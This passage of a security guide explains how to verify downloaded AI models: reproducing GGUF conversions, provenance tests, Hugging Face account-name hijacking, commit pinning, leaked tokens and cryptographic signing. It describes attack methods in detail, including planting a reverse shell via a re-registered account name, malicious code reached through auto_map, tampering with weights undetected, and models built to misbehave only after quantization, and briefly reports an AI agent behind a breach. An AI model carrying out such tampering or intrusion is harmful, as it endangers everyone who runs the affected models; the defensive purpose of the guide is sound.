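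A different template can also be an honest mistake or an improvement. Patodiya tested two converted copies of a DeepSeek programming model. Neither copy included a template, so Ollama used a generic one, and the copies solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming problems. With the right template, the same files solved 98 and 101. A converter who repairs a template helps users, but should explain the change so that users can tell it from tampering.

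### Using the developer's conversion or making one

There are five ways to check a converted copy or avoid having to, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Method | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use the developer's own conversion | the developer published this file | a conversion that works badly |
| Convert the original yourself | the file comes from the developer's weights | poor settings |
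| Repeat the uploader's recipe and compare | the weights are an honest conversion | a changed tokenizer or template |
| Test statistically for descent | the two models are related | small malicious changes |
| Read the converter's record | the uploader describes a plausible process | any false statement in it |

Hugging Face advises developers to publish quantized versions in a separate repository and link them to the original. Users can check such a repository as they would any other official one, by confirming that the account belongs to the developer.

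The word "official" can mislead here, because Ollama runs its own library of models but didn't develop most of them. Patodiya tested 305 downloads of models that can write code from that library and found seven that solved at most 6 of the 164 problems. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' weights, and every tensor (a block of the numbers that make up a model) matched. Compression, not tampering, had ruined the files, and the library's pages had no warning. Four of the seven were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at different compression levels. Qwen itself offers only two of those levels, and its own files solved 102 and 125 problems.

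If the developer offers no conversion, users can make one. Qwen's documentation explains how to do this with llama.cpp in two steps. A script called convert-hf-to-gguf.py first puts the original weights into a GGUF file. A second command then compresses them, here to about 8 bits each for an 8-billion-parameter model:

`./llama-quantize Qwen3-8B-F32.gguf Qwen3-8B-Q8_0.gguf Q8_0`

The main drawback is that the user has to download the full original, which is about 55 GB instead of 18 for Qwen3.8-27B. llama.cpp's documentation also recommends GGUF-my-repo, a page on Hugging Face that does the conversion without any setup. Someone who uses it has to trust whoever runs that page instead of an unknown uploader.

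People who convert models themselves can run into the same problem as Ollama. Without an imatrix, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved none of the problems at four compression levels of about 2 to 3 bits. With one, it solved between 76 and 113 at three of those levels. The 1.5-billion-parameter version kept working without an imatrix, so it is hard to predict which models will break. The 4-bit version of the 3B model worked well. It makes sense to test any heavily compressed model briefly before relying on it. Patodiya's screening test has 15 problems and takes about 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

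Careful conversion can't make an untrustworthy original safe. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that seem harmless at full precision and misbehave only after quantization.

### Repeating someone else's conversion

Someone who has the original can also repeat the uploader's conversion and check whether the results match. This is common for ordinary software. Independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigated how often GGUF conversions can be reproduced.

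A developer can digitally sign a model's original weights, but most people who run models at home use a compressed file that somebody else made. If whoever converted it signs that file, the signature confirms who made it. It doesn't show that the file came from the developer's weights, since a dishonest person can sign an altered model just as easily.

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. They then checked whether an outsider could get everything needed to repeat each conversion:

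| Information available to outsiders | Repositories (of 198) |
|---|---|
| Original weights and any imatrix | 148 |
| llama.cpp release, stated on the model card | 19 |
| Compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting | 0 |
| Everything needed | 0 |

The count of 148 is generous, because a fine-tuned model's "base model" field may link to the parent model instead of the weights that the converter compressed. Hardly any file could have passed the checks that came out at zero, because GGUF has no standard field for these technical details. The result shows that converters don't record enough, but not that their files are impossible to reproduce.

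The details matter because a processor calculating a × b + c can round once, at the end, or twice, after the multiplication and again after the addition. The difference is tiny, but it can change the choice between two nearly equal scales, such as 0.019 and 0.020 in the example above, and therefore the stored weights. With recent versions of llama.cpp, ordinary PCs round twice by default and recent Macs round once.

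Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four of bartowski's repositories, all conversions of Qwen models. Using only the model cards, they reproduced the weights of one file. The cards mainly lacked the exact format of each tensor, which the label "Q4_K_M" doesn't specify but anyone can read from the compressed file's header. With that information, they reproduced seven of the eight on a PC. On a Mac set to round twice, they reproduced five, and two more differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros.

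Liu and Tsai could not reproduce the eighth file, which bartowski had made with an older release of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it is built on. Their best attempt matched 170 of its 339 tensors. For one small model, they tried all 23 compressed versions. None matched when they used only the model card, but all 23 matched once they had the formats. A model from IBM gave similar results, but bartowski had converted it too. Liu and Tsai note that bartowski discloses more than most publishers, so the success rate for other converters may well be lower.

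The imatrix has to come from whoever converted the model. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same sample text with the same release of llama.cpp, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but this was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

Accepting a near match is risky. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about two million small, scattered changes that looked like normal differences between computers. A targeted attack needed far fewer. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly adjusting the numbers for a single word, and none of their statistical measures detected the change. A near match therefore doesn't rule out tampering, but it is no reason to accuse the converter, who may have used a different computer.

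Anyone who repeats a conversion to check a downloaded copy should compare the two files tensor by tensor, because the whole-file hashes can differ even when every weight is the same. One cause is that llama.cpp writes the path of the importance matrix (imatrix) on the computer that did the conversion into the file. Comparing tensors skips the metadata, which includes the tokenizer and chat template, so those need a separate check.

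Liu and Tsai propose a two-part remedy. First, llama.cpp should round the same way on every computer. A proposed change would do this, though the project had not accepted it by September 2026. The loss in quality seems negligible. On a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, the score rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% difference that may be due to chance. Second, converters should sign a list of everything that went into the file, including hashes of the original weights and the imatrix, the formats, the software settings, and the tokenizer and template. Independent volunteers could then repeat the conversion and publish the result in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Most users would only have to look up their file in the log.

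Having volunteers rebuild converted copies from the originals would expose a converter who altered the weights, and it would require little of honest converters. Finding volunteers would probably be harder, since they would have to download every original. Rebuilding also wouldn't protect against a malicious original, because the volunteers would reproduce the harmful file exactly.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

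Even when nobody can repeat the conversion, a user can test whether the weights come from the claimed original. The tool *modelDNA* does this without downloading either model in full. It reads blocks of weights from the same positions in both models and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of numbers are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For a Q4_K_M version of Mistral-7B, the tool read 149 MB of a 4.4 GB file. The similarity was 0.998 with the true original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

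The tool combines this with three other measures. In a test on 13 models with well-documented parents, it picked the right parent every time, and it raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, so the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 3%, assuming the comparisons were independent.

The bigger problem is that a tampered copy is also derived from the original. At 4 bits or fewer, the tool can't reliably distinguish a compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned model. Even at full precision, it labelled one version of Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2 with a similarity of 0.9998, as a quantized copy. A model that an attacker had retrained slightly to add a hidden behavior would probably get the same label. The test is good at detecting a file that contains the wrong model, but a high score doesn't show that the file is safe.

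Some tests need only a model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models thousands of short, random prompts and counted how often a suspected copy and its possible parent produced the same next token. They compared this with how often the suspected copy matched control models that are not its parent. Suppose a model matches Qwen on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 900. The gap between 50% and 30% is much too large to be chance, so the model probably comes from Qwen.

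On two collections totaling over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. The test's accuracy depends heavily on the controls. With only four, picked at random, the share of correct results fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, where the models were more varied. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test. It is most useful for online services, where the weights are hidden, because somebody who has downloaded a GGUF file can compare the weights directly.

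Tests based on weights can work even after a lot of retraining. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a model with 750 billion tokens of further training, and confirmed that the leaked model Miqu-70B came from Llama 2. But rearranging a model's internal units to hide its origin can defeat the simpler tests. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses singular values, which summarize a matrix and don't depend on the order of its rows and columns. Its tests clearly separated related models from unrelated ones. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that heavy retraining, or removing whole parts of a network, can substantially weaken methods based on weights.

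Published error rates also tend to look worse when other researchers check them. *SELF* (2025) reports that REEF, an earlier method that compares models' internal activity, raised far too many false alarms. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) identifies four weaknesses common among fingerprinting methods and describes attacks that exploit them.

These tests often feature in public disputes, so a false alarm can do damage. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the connection, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that coarse weight statistics often fail to tell models apart, so a single high correlation cannot settle such a case.

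A developer may have better evidence than any outsider of whether a copy came from its model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's training examples, since later examples leave stronger traces. Users usually can't run this test because few developers publish that order.

### What established converters publish

Instead of doing any of this, many users will choose a converter they have heard of. The better-known ones publish a lot about how they made their files. Bartowski's page for Qwen3.8-27B links to the original model and names the llama.cpp release, b10419. It also provides the imatrix and the sample text used to compute it, which mixes ordinary prose with conversations in which a model reasons or uses tools. Another converter's page, *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, includes the conversion script, the average number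 of bits per weight and a measurement of how well the compressed model predicts text.

Anyone could copy these details into a fake repository, and the account anthfu gave its malicious uploads typical GGUF names. A good prediction score also wouldn't reveal a targeted change like the one Liu and Tsai made. The record is valuable mainly because other people can test it. Liu and Tsai's successful rebuilds are good evidence that bartowski converted those files honestly, and some reason to trust the account's other work. Bartowski's page for Qwen3.8-27B doesn't list the compiler or processor, but it includes the imatrix and the release is recent, so someone with a PC and room for the 55 GB original has a fair chance of reproducing the file.

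## Accounts and names that change hands

A user who has found a developer's official repository normally writes its name into a program and doesn't look it up again. The program may use that name for years, during which the developer might close the account, sell the company or leak a login token. The name could then lead to a stranger's files.

### How a stranger can take over a name

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the main study of this problem, *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), in September 2025. The study illustrates the problem with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images.

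If DentalAI deletes its Hugging Face account, programs that request DentalAI/toothfAIry get a 404 "not found" error. But Hugging Face makes the account name available again, so a stranger can register it, create a repository called toothfAIry and upload different files. The programs then download the stranger's files without an error.

Suppose a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the toothfAIry model to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one with HTTP status 307, so existing code keeps working. The redirect stops working once a stranger registers DentalAI and uploads a model that is also called toothfAIry.

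| | Account deleted | Model transferred, then account deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before | original files | original files |
| After the developer leaves | error 404 | original files, through a redirect (307) |
| After a stranger re-creates the name | stranger's files | stranger's files |

A transfer is more dangerous than a deletion because the program never stops working. After a deletion, somebody will probably notice the error and replace the model, although a program that runs once a month could happen not to run while the model is missing.

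Neither a 404 error nor a redirect proves that a name is free. A private repository also returns a 404 to outsiders, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*. Strangers can't take over a redirect while the old account still exists, because two accounts can't have the same name. Anyone who gets either response should look up the account itself.

Honest developers also reuse names. Programs that request EleutherAI's pythia-14m, for instance, now get the replacement model with no error.

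### The 2023 version, AI Jacking

The security company Legit Security had already described the redirect problem in October 2023 (Security Boulevard, *Legit Discovers “AI Jacking” Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform*, 2023; Legit Security, *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted by the Hugging Face*). Its researchers renamed a test account from "high-rep-account" to "new-high-rep-account", saw that requests for the old name still worked, and found that anyone could register it.

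Hugging Face has no public list of former names, so the researchers collected model names from archived copies of the site in the Wayback Machine. They requested each model and looked for redirects. They found tens of accounts that a stranger could hijack this way, and probably missed others because the archive hadn't saved every page.

One of the old names was sberbank-ai, which Legit Security registered after the owner renamed the account ai-forever. The account's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

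Hugging Face replied that it already had a system for retiring popular names, which prevents anyone from registering them again. The system had not retired sberbank-ai, and staff added it by hand after the report. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* adds that the automatic system covered only the most popular models. Staff had to retire other names manually, and Legit Security's co-founder Liav Caspi doubted that this would work at scale.

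### Cloud services that pass on the problem

Some people get Hugging Face models through a cloud company without visiting the hub. Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running models, lets customers deploy many of them directly. A green check mark means Google has verified that the model can run there. Saraf and Balassiano found several check-marked models whose authors had deleted their accounts.

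They registered one of the available account names and created a model with the same name as the original. The model contained a hidden reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and waits for commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control of the container running it, a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The check mark correctly showed that the model would run, but it didn't show who now owned the account name.

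The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint. An attacker could use those permissions to gain initial access to a customer's Azure environment. The researchers removed the malicious code from both models after the tests.

The researchers told Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks deployment. This removes most of the risk, but an attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion might do so before the next scan, which would then find nothing wrong if it only checks whether the account exists. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* reports that both companies have taken steps, but Saraf and Balassiano describe no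 change at Microsoft.

Kaggle also offers thousands of models that came from Hugging Face, and the researchers found several whose names a stranger could take over. A Kaggle user is even less likely to notice, because the deleted account was on Hugging Face.

Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub for code that fetches models from Hugging Face and checked whether each model author's account still existed. Thousands of projects, some of them well known, used account names that a stranger could register. They don't report how many of these projects are still in use, and the only attacks they describe are their own demonstrations. Still, an attack requires little more than opening an account, and the names are easy to find in public code.

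Developers can search their own code for such names. Saraf and Balassiano recommend checking more than the lines that load models, because names also appear in default settings, comments and example notebooks, and someone may copy them from there later. If a name redirects to a new one, the simplest fix is to use the new name instead.

### What Hugging Face does with freed names now

Hugging Face doesn't seem to publish its rules for reusing freed names. In 2023 it blocked some popular names from reuse. In 2025 Unit 42 could still register names listed in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, so the block, if it was still in place, didn't cover some important models.

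In the 2026 forum thread *How to change your username*, a participant who searched the documentation found that Hugging Face promises a redirect when a user renames or transfers a single repository. The participant found no such promise for renaming an organization, and nothing about whether the old name stays reserved. Another user reported being able to change an account's name only once. If that is a general rule, it limits how many names each account can free, but it doesn't prevent strangers from taking those names.

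Abandoned accounts are safer than deleted ones. A reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, apparently from Hugging Face staff, says the company does not remove inactive accounts or give their names to other people. A developer who moves to a new organization can therefore protect old users by keeping the old account, even if empty. The account still needs a secure password, because anyone who breaks into it can re-create the old models.

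Other platforms handle this problem in different ways. Garrett Calpouzos of the security company Sonatype told Hackread that some replace a deleted package with a placeholder so that nobody can reclaim its name. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse a renamed repository's old name, because doing so affects the redirects. GitHub doesn't redirect Actions, which are scripts that run automatically when a project changes. A workflow that uses the old name fails with the error "repository not found". This is inconvenient, but it makes the workflow's owner update the name before a stranger can take advantage of the old one.

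### Pinning to an exact commit

Users don't have to wait for the hub to change its rules. They can pin the model, which means requesting one exact commit in addition to the name:

`AutoModelForTokenClassification.from_pretrained("openai/privacy-filter", revision="COMMIT")`

Here COMMIT stands for the full 40-character hash. According to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, `revision` also accepts a branch or tag name and defaults to the `main` branch. A branch is a line of development that moves forward with each new commit. A tag is a label that an owner attaches to one commit, usually to mark a release. For example, the tag v1.0 in the dataset bigcode/the-stack has pointed to a commit that begins with c37a8cd.

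Only the commit hash protects against a takeover. Anyone with write access to a repository can create and delete its branches and tags, as Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* explains, so a stranger who has registered an old name can create a tag called v1.0. The stranger can't choose a commit's hash, because Git calculates it from the files and their history.

| Value of `revision` | If a stranger re-creates the name | If a thief gets into the real account |
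|---|---|---|
| none | stranger's files | the thief's latest files |
| a tag such as v1.0 | stranger's files, or an error if there is no such tag | possibly the thief's files, since the tag can move |
| full commit hash | an error, or the original files | the original files, or an error if the thief deletes them |

Legit Security reports that Hugging Face recommends pinning a download to a specific commit because a pinned download fails after a hijacking. The one exception is when the hijacker has copied the original repository with its whole history. The requested commit then exists in the copy and the download works, but this is harmless because the downloaded files are still the developer's.

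Pinning the commit would also have helped with Pythia. A researcher who had pinned the old pythia-14m should now get an error instead of a result from the wrong model, because the old model's commits moved with it to its new name.

A user who has downloaded and checked a model can find the hash on disk, where it is the name of the subfolder in `snapshots`. Copying all 40 characters is best, since a shortened hash is easier to forge.

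Programs often load the tokenizer and the model on separate lines of code, and each line needs its own pin. If only the model is pinned, a stranger could still supply an altered tokenizer.

Pinning also prevents the rarer problem of a user getting files from two different commits, which may happen if a developer updates main during a download. A reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that the loading software records the current commit at the start but may still request the latest version of main for files it fetches one at a time. With a full hash, every request is for the same commit.

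Comparing file hashes is still necessary when a pinned download comes from a mirror, because a dishonest mirror operator can send different files.

### Code from a second repository

A pin covers one repository, but a model's code can come from another. The `auto_map` setting in `config.json` can refer to code in a different repository, written as that repository's name, two hyphens and the name of the code. If the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`, the software downloads and runs that code.

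Pinning the first model fixes its reference to the second repository, but not the code in that repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a separate option, `code_revision`, for pinning the code. Without it, the library uses the latest code, which the second repository's owner can change at any time. If the owner deletes the account, a stranger can take over the name and supply code to everyone who uses the first model, including those who pinned it.

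A flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, made this riskier. One part of vLLM followed the `auto_map` reference and ran the code even when the user had set `trust_remote_code` to False, according to *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025), an attacker could publish a harmless-looking model whose settings pointed to a second, malicious repository. Anyone who inspected only the first repository would have found no malicious code. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

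Before pinning a model that needs custom code, it makes sense to check the `auto_map` entries in config.json for a double hyphen (`--`), which means the code is in a second repository. If there is one, the user can pin that repository with `code_revision`, or copy its code into a private folder and change the reference.

### Commits that the developer never accepted

Someone who uses the correct account name and a full commit hash can still download an outsider's files. Hugging Face lets users propose changes to other people's repositories, unless the owner has turned this off. *Pull requests and Discussions* explains that Hugging Face stores the proposed commits in the original repository, under a name such as refs/pr/42. Cloning the repository doesn't download them by default, but anyone can request them.

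An attacker could propose a change to openai/privacy-filter that adds a malicious file, then write a tutorial that loads the model with `revision="refs/pr/42"`. The proposed commit's full hash should also work, since the hub stores that commit in the same repository. The tutorial would look unusually careful because it names the official account and pins an exact version, but OpenAI would never have approved the files.

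To check a hash from a tutorial, a user can open the official repository's commit history for main and look for it there. Someone who has cloned the repository can use Git instead:

`git merge-base --is-ancestor COMMIT origin/main`

The command succeeds only if the commit is in main's history. A missing hash doesn't prove bad intent, because an accepted proposal can get a new hash when the owner merges it. Either way, pinning a commit on main is safer.

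Owners can also accept a bad proposal by mistake. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that HiddenLayer found attackers could send malicious proposals to any repository through Hugging Face's own service for converting models to safetensors. An owner might well trust a proposal from Hugging Face. If the owner accepted it, the malicious commit would be on main and would pass the check above.

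### When someone gets into the real account

A stolen account keeps the developer's links and the badge, so most checks on the publisher don't reveal the theft. The thief often doesn't need a password, because programs log in to the hub with a token, a long string of characters that people sometimes leave in public code by accident.

In November 2023 the company Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub for exposed Hugging Face API tokens. It found 1,681 that still worked, with access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to SecurityWeek. Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could change organizations' repositories. According to TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*, the researchers had full access to the repositories for Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom. They could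 have replaced files that many people were downloading from the correct address.

No attacker is known to have used the tokens to change a famous model before Lasso found them, but anyone could have run the same search earlier. Lasso's figures cover only tokens left in public.

Tokens leak in other ways too. About six months after Lasso's report, Hugging Face announced in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* that somebody may have gained access to secrets stored in Spaces, the small apps that users run on the hub. It revoked some of the tokens involved and abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organization, which made it easier to trace who had done what. In 2026 the security company Aikido reported that Hugging Face's download software had been saving tokens in files that other users of the same computer could often read. Version 1.16.0 fixed this problem, which would have been a danger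 on a university's shared machines. Hugging Face itself suffered a break-in in July 2026, though Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models.

The number of people who can cause such a leak depends on how an organization manages its members' access. In a free organization, every member has access to everything by default, so a thief may be able to do as much with a trainee's token as with the chief engineer's. Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens, which owners can restrict to particular repositories and actions.

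A user who pinned a model to a specific commit before the theft still gets the original files, because the thief's changes are in newer commits. If the thief deletes the repository, the pinned download fails, but a computer that already has the files can normally keep using them.

Pinning a model during the attack makes things worse, because the newest hash then belongs to the thief's commit. The user may keep downloading that commit after the developer has regained control. Developers usually repair a repository by adding a new commit, which leaves the bad one in the history under its old hash. Pinned users would have to hear about the attack and change the hash themselves to get the repaired version, which unpinned users would get at their next download.

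One precaution is to pin a commit that has been public for a few weeks, so that other people have had time to notice a problem. Another is to compare the new commit with the previous one. A commit described as a spelling correction to the model card shouldn't change the hash of the weights or add a script.

### What a pin costs

Users who pin a model to one commit avoid an attacker's later changes, but they also miss the developer's repairs. A new commit may correct a chat template, replace corrupted weights or close a security hole in the model's code, and the software won't download it until somebody changes the pin. For instance, anyone who pinned a damaged Pythia file will keep downloading it after EleutherAI has repaired the repository.

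Opinions differ on whether everyone should pin model revisions despite this drawback. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning in general. In *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security*, Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, says it is unnecessary in some cases. It recommends pinning for models that need `trust_remote_code`, for tests that must use the same files each time, and for applications with strict security rules.

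Pinning matters most when a model comes with code, because a bad update can take over the user's computer immediately. It matters less for a safetensors model that needs no custom code, where a swap would more likely produce wrong answers. But a pin takes one line, and most models rarely change after their first few weeks, so pinning usually has little downside if somebody checks for updates every month or two. That person should read the list of changed files before moving the pin, because accepting every update automatically is the same as having no pin.

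### Keeping a private copy

A pin can't keep a model available after its owner deletes it. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend checking and scanning the repository, then copying it to storage the user controls. The program loads the model from a local folder or a company server, so nothing that happens to the original account can change the files.

Companies can download models from their own repository without rewriting much code. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* explains how to set `HF_ENDPOINT` so that Hugging Face's tools use a repository in Artifactory, JFrog's storage system for software. If the repository fetches missing models from the hub on request, however, the first download still depends on who owns the name at the time. To protect itself against a name changing hands, a company has to pin and check each model before saving it. Otherwise, it may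 store the new owner's files and distribute them to its staff.

A program that loads a model from a local folder may still download code from the hub if the saved config.json refers to code in a second repository. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` blocks such requests, so any missing file causes an error that the user can investigate.

A private copy takes up disk space and, like a pinned version, doesn't receive updates. It also needs protection, because an employee or intruder who can write to the folder can change the model for everyone who uses it. Saving the list of SHA-256 hashes in a separate place, where fewer people have write access, makes it possible to check the files again later. The list should also record the original repository and the full commit hash, since the original page may be gone when somebody needs to trace the model.

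## Cryptographic signatures on models

Most of the checks described so far depend on the hub's own records: the official hashes, the commit history and the creation dates. An intruder who controlled the hub's servers could change both a model and the records that would reveal the change. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but users who had saved no hashes of their own had to rely on that statement.

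A developer's signature on a model ties a list of file hashes to a person or company. Anyone can verify it without relying on the hub that hosts the model.

Signing requires a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The principle works the same way with tiny invented numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the list of files has a hash of 5:

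- To sign the list, the developer calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides it by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. That remainder is the signature.
- To check it, a user calculates 14³ = 2,744 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the hash.

If an intruder replaces a file, the list's hash changes, say to 6. The old signature still gives 5, so the check fails, and the intruder can't calculate a new signature without the private key. Real private keys are very large because anyone could guess one as small as 7. Although some signing tools use a different formula, the public key can always check a signature but can't make one.

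### Signed commits

Git controls who can upload to a repository, but it doesn't check the author's name on a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* notes that anyone can make a commit as "Elon Musk <elon@tesla.com>", and GitHub will link it to Musk's profile. Similarly, a member of a company's account, or a thief with a trainee's token, could upload a change under another member's name.

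Developers can sign their commits with GPG, a widely used encryption program. The developer creates a pair of keys, adds the public one to their Hugging Face account and signs each commit with the private one. Hugging Face marks the commit "Verified" if the signature matches a key on the account, and "Unverified" if it can't confirm the signature. Unsigned commits have no label.

A signed commit covers the whole repository, so someone who corrects a typo in the model card and signs the commit has technically signed the weights too, perhaps without looking at them.

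The label is less useful against a break-in at the hub, because the hub decides where to show it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, a 2024 study, found that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys and that public key servers had few of them, so the researchers, who had tried to check the signatures independently, ended up relying on the hub's own labels. A developer can solve this by putting its public key on its website, so that users can download it and run `git verify-commit` themselves.

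In an August 2022 snapshot of Hugging Face, Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Of the 199 organizations with a verification badge, only two had a repository with signed commits. Hugging Face now has nearly 50 times as many models, and nobody seems to have repeated the count, so today's share could be quite different.

Signing is more common in ordinary software, but the figures depend on what researchers include. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33% of 869,437 commits. Many of those signatures came from GitHub itself, which automatically signs changes people make on its website. Among commits pushed from people's own computers, the share was just under 10%. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.6%. Jiang and colleagues counted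 any repository with at least one signed commit, so the gap between models and other software in 2022 was probably even larger than the difference between these percentages.

### Signing a whole model

A newer method signs the model's folder directly, without relying on Git. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, developed it with Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others. The first stable version of the tool came out in April 2025. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented the file format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

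Developers can use an ordinary private key, a company certificate or Sigstore, an open-source service that replaces a permanent key with a login. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the tool. With a Sigstore login, it works like this:

1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, leaving out Git's own records.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list.
3. The developer logs in through Google, GitHub, Microsoft or another accepted provider. Sigstore then issues a certificate that connects a temporary key to that login. It expires soon afterward.
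4. The tool signs the list and saves the list, signature and certificate in a small file, often named model.sig.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. New entries can go in, but nobody can change or delete old ones unnoticed. The signature file includes proof of the entry.
6. The user's copy of the tool checks the signature, the certificate and the proof. It then computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the signed list.

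The log entry lets people check the signature years after the certificate has expired. The signature is in a separate file, model.sig, which can be copied along with the model, so a user who downloads both from a mirror doesn't have to fetch the official hashes and compare them by hand.

Developers who sign with a login don't have to keep a private key safe for years, but the security of their login account becomes more important. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the service accepts a valid login from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. A thief who gets into the developer's Google account could therefore sign models as the developer.

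The developer may notice the thief's signature in the public log. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make, and is building a program that does this automatically. If nobody watches, the thief's signature goes unnoticed and still passes every check.

Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default and argues that its log would ensure all users get exactly the same model. That seems too strong, because a developer, or a thief with the developer's login, could sign two versions and send them to different people, and both would pass verification. The log would make the second signature visible to anyone who looks.

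Legitimate files can also fail the check. The signature normally covers the model card, so a developer who corrects a typo there has to sign again. A user who clones a repository without Git LFS may have pointer files instead of the weights, and those have different hashes. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, which explains how to check its Granite models, warns about pointer files and about any files the user has added to the folder. It makes sense to try a fresh download before suspecting an attack.

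### Knowing whose signature to expect

A valid signature shows that somebody signed the files. An impostor can sign files too.

Suppose the person behind the fake Privacy Filter had signed that repository, malicious scripts included, using the invented address release@open-oss.example. Sigstore would correctly confirm that the signer could log in with that address. The log would contain the signature, and every file would match the list. Whether the user noticed anything would depend on where they got the address to check against:

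| Source of the expected address | Address | Result for the fake |
|---|---|---|
| The fake's model card | release@open-oss.example | passes |
| The fake's signature file | release@open-oss.example | passes |
| The real developer's website | models@developer.example | fails |

The tool has no default signer, so the user must always supply an address and a login provider:

`model_signing verify FOLDER --signature model.sig --identity ADDRESS --identity_provider PROVIDER`

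Having to enter the expected signer's address should make people stop and think, but many will copy the whole command from the model card, with the impostor's address already filled in. The address has to come from a place that only the developer can edit, just as the link to an official account does. For example, the repository for OpenAI's Privacy Filter includes a model.sig file, but users still need to learn from OpenAI which signer to expect.

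IBM gives this information on its own website. For Granite models up to version 4.2, the signer should be Granite.Preview@ibm.com, using IBM's login service.

From version 5.0 onward, IBM uses a certificate that traces back to DigiCert, a company that sells certificates to many businesses. The verification command specifies DigiCert's root certificate but not IBM, so it might also succeed for a model signed by another DigiCert customer. To confirm that the signer is IBM, a user also has to check that the output contains the three certificate fingerprints IBM lists, each a hash of one certificate.

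NVIDIA lets users download its certificate from the same catalogue as its models, so someone who broke into the catalogue could replace both. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that a check of the signer alone will accept anything that signer has ever signed. An attacker who controls the storage could therefore replace a model with an older version that has a known flaw, or with a different model from the same developer. IBM's instructions give the same signer address for all signed Granite models up to 4.2, so a signed copy of Granite 4.0 in a folder labeled 4.2 should pass. Kliukovkin suggests also checking the model's name and, where possible, its version. There is still no settled way to make sure that a signed model is the latest one.

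### Signing only the weights

Some developers and companies sign the weights but not the smaller files, which are easier to edit and look less important. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested the weakness this leaves in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They looked at wrappers (the scripts and templates that prepare a user's request for the model and format its answer) and the settings files that wrappers read.

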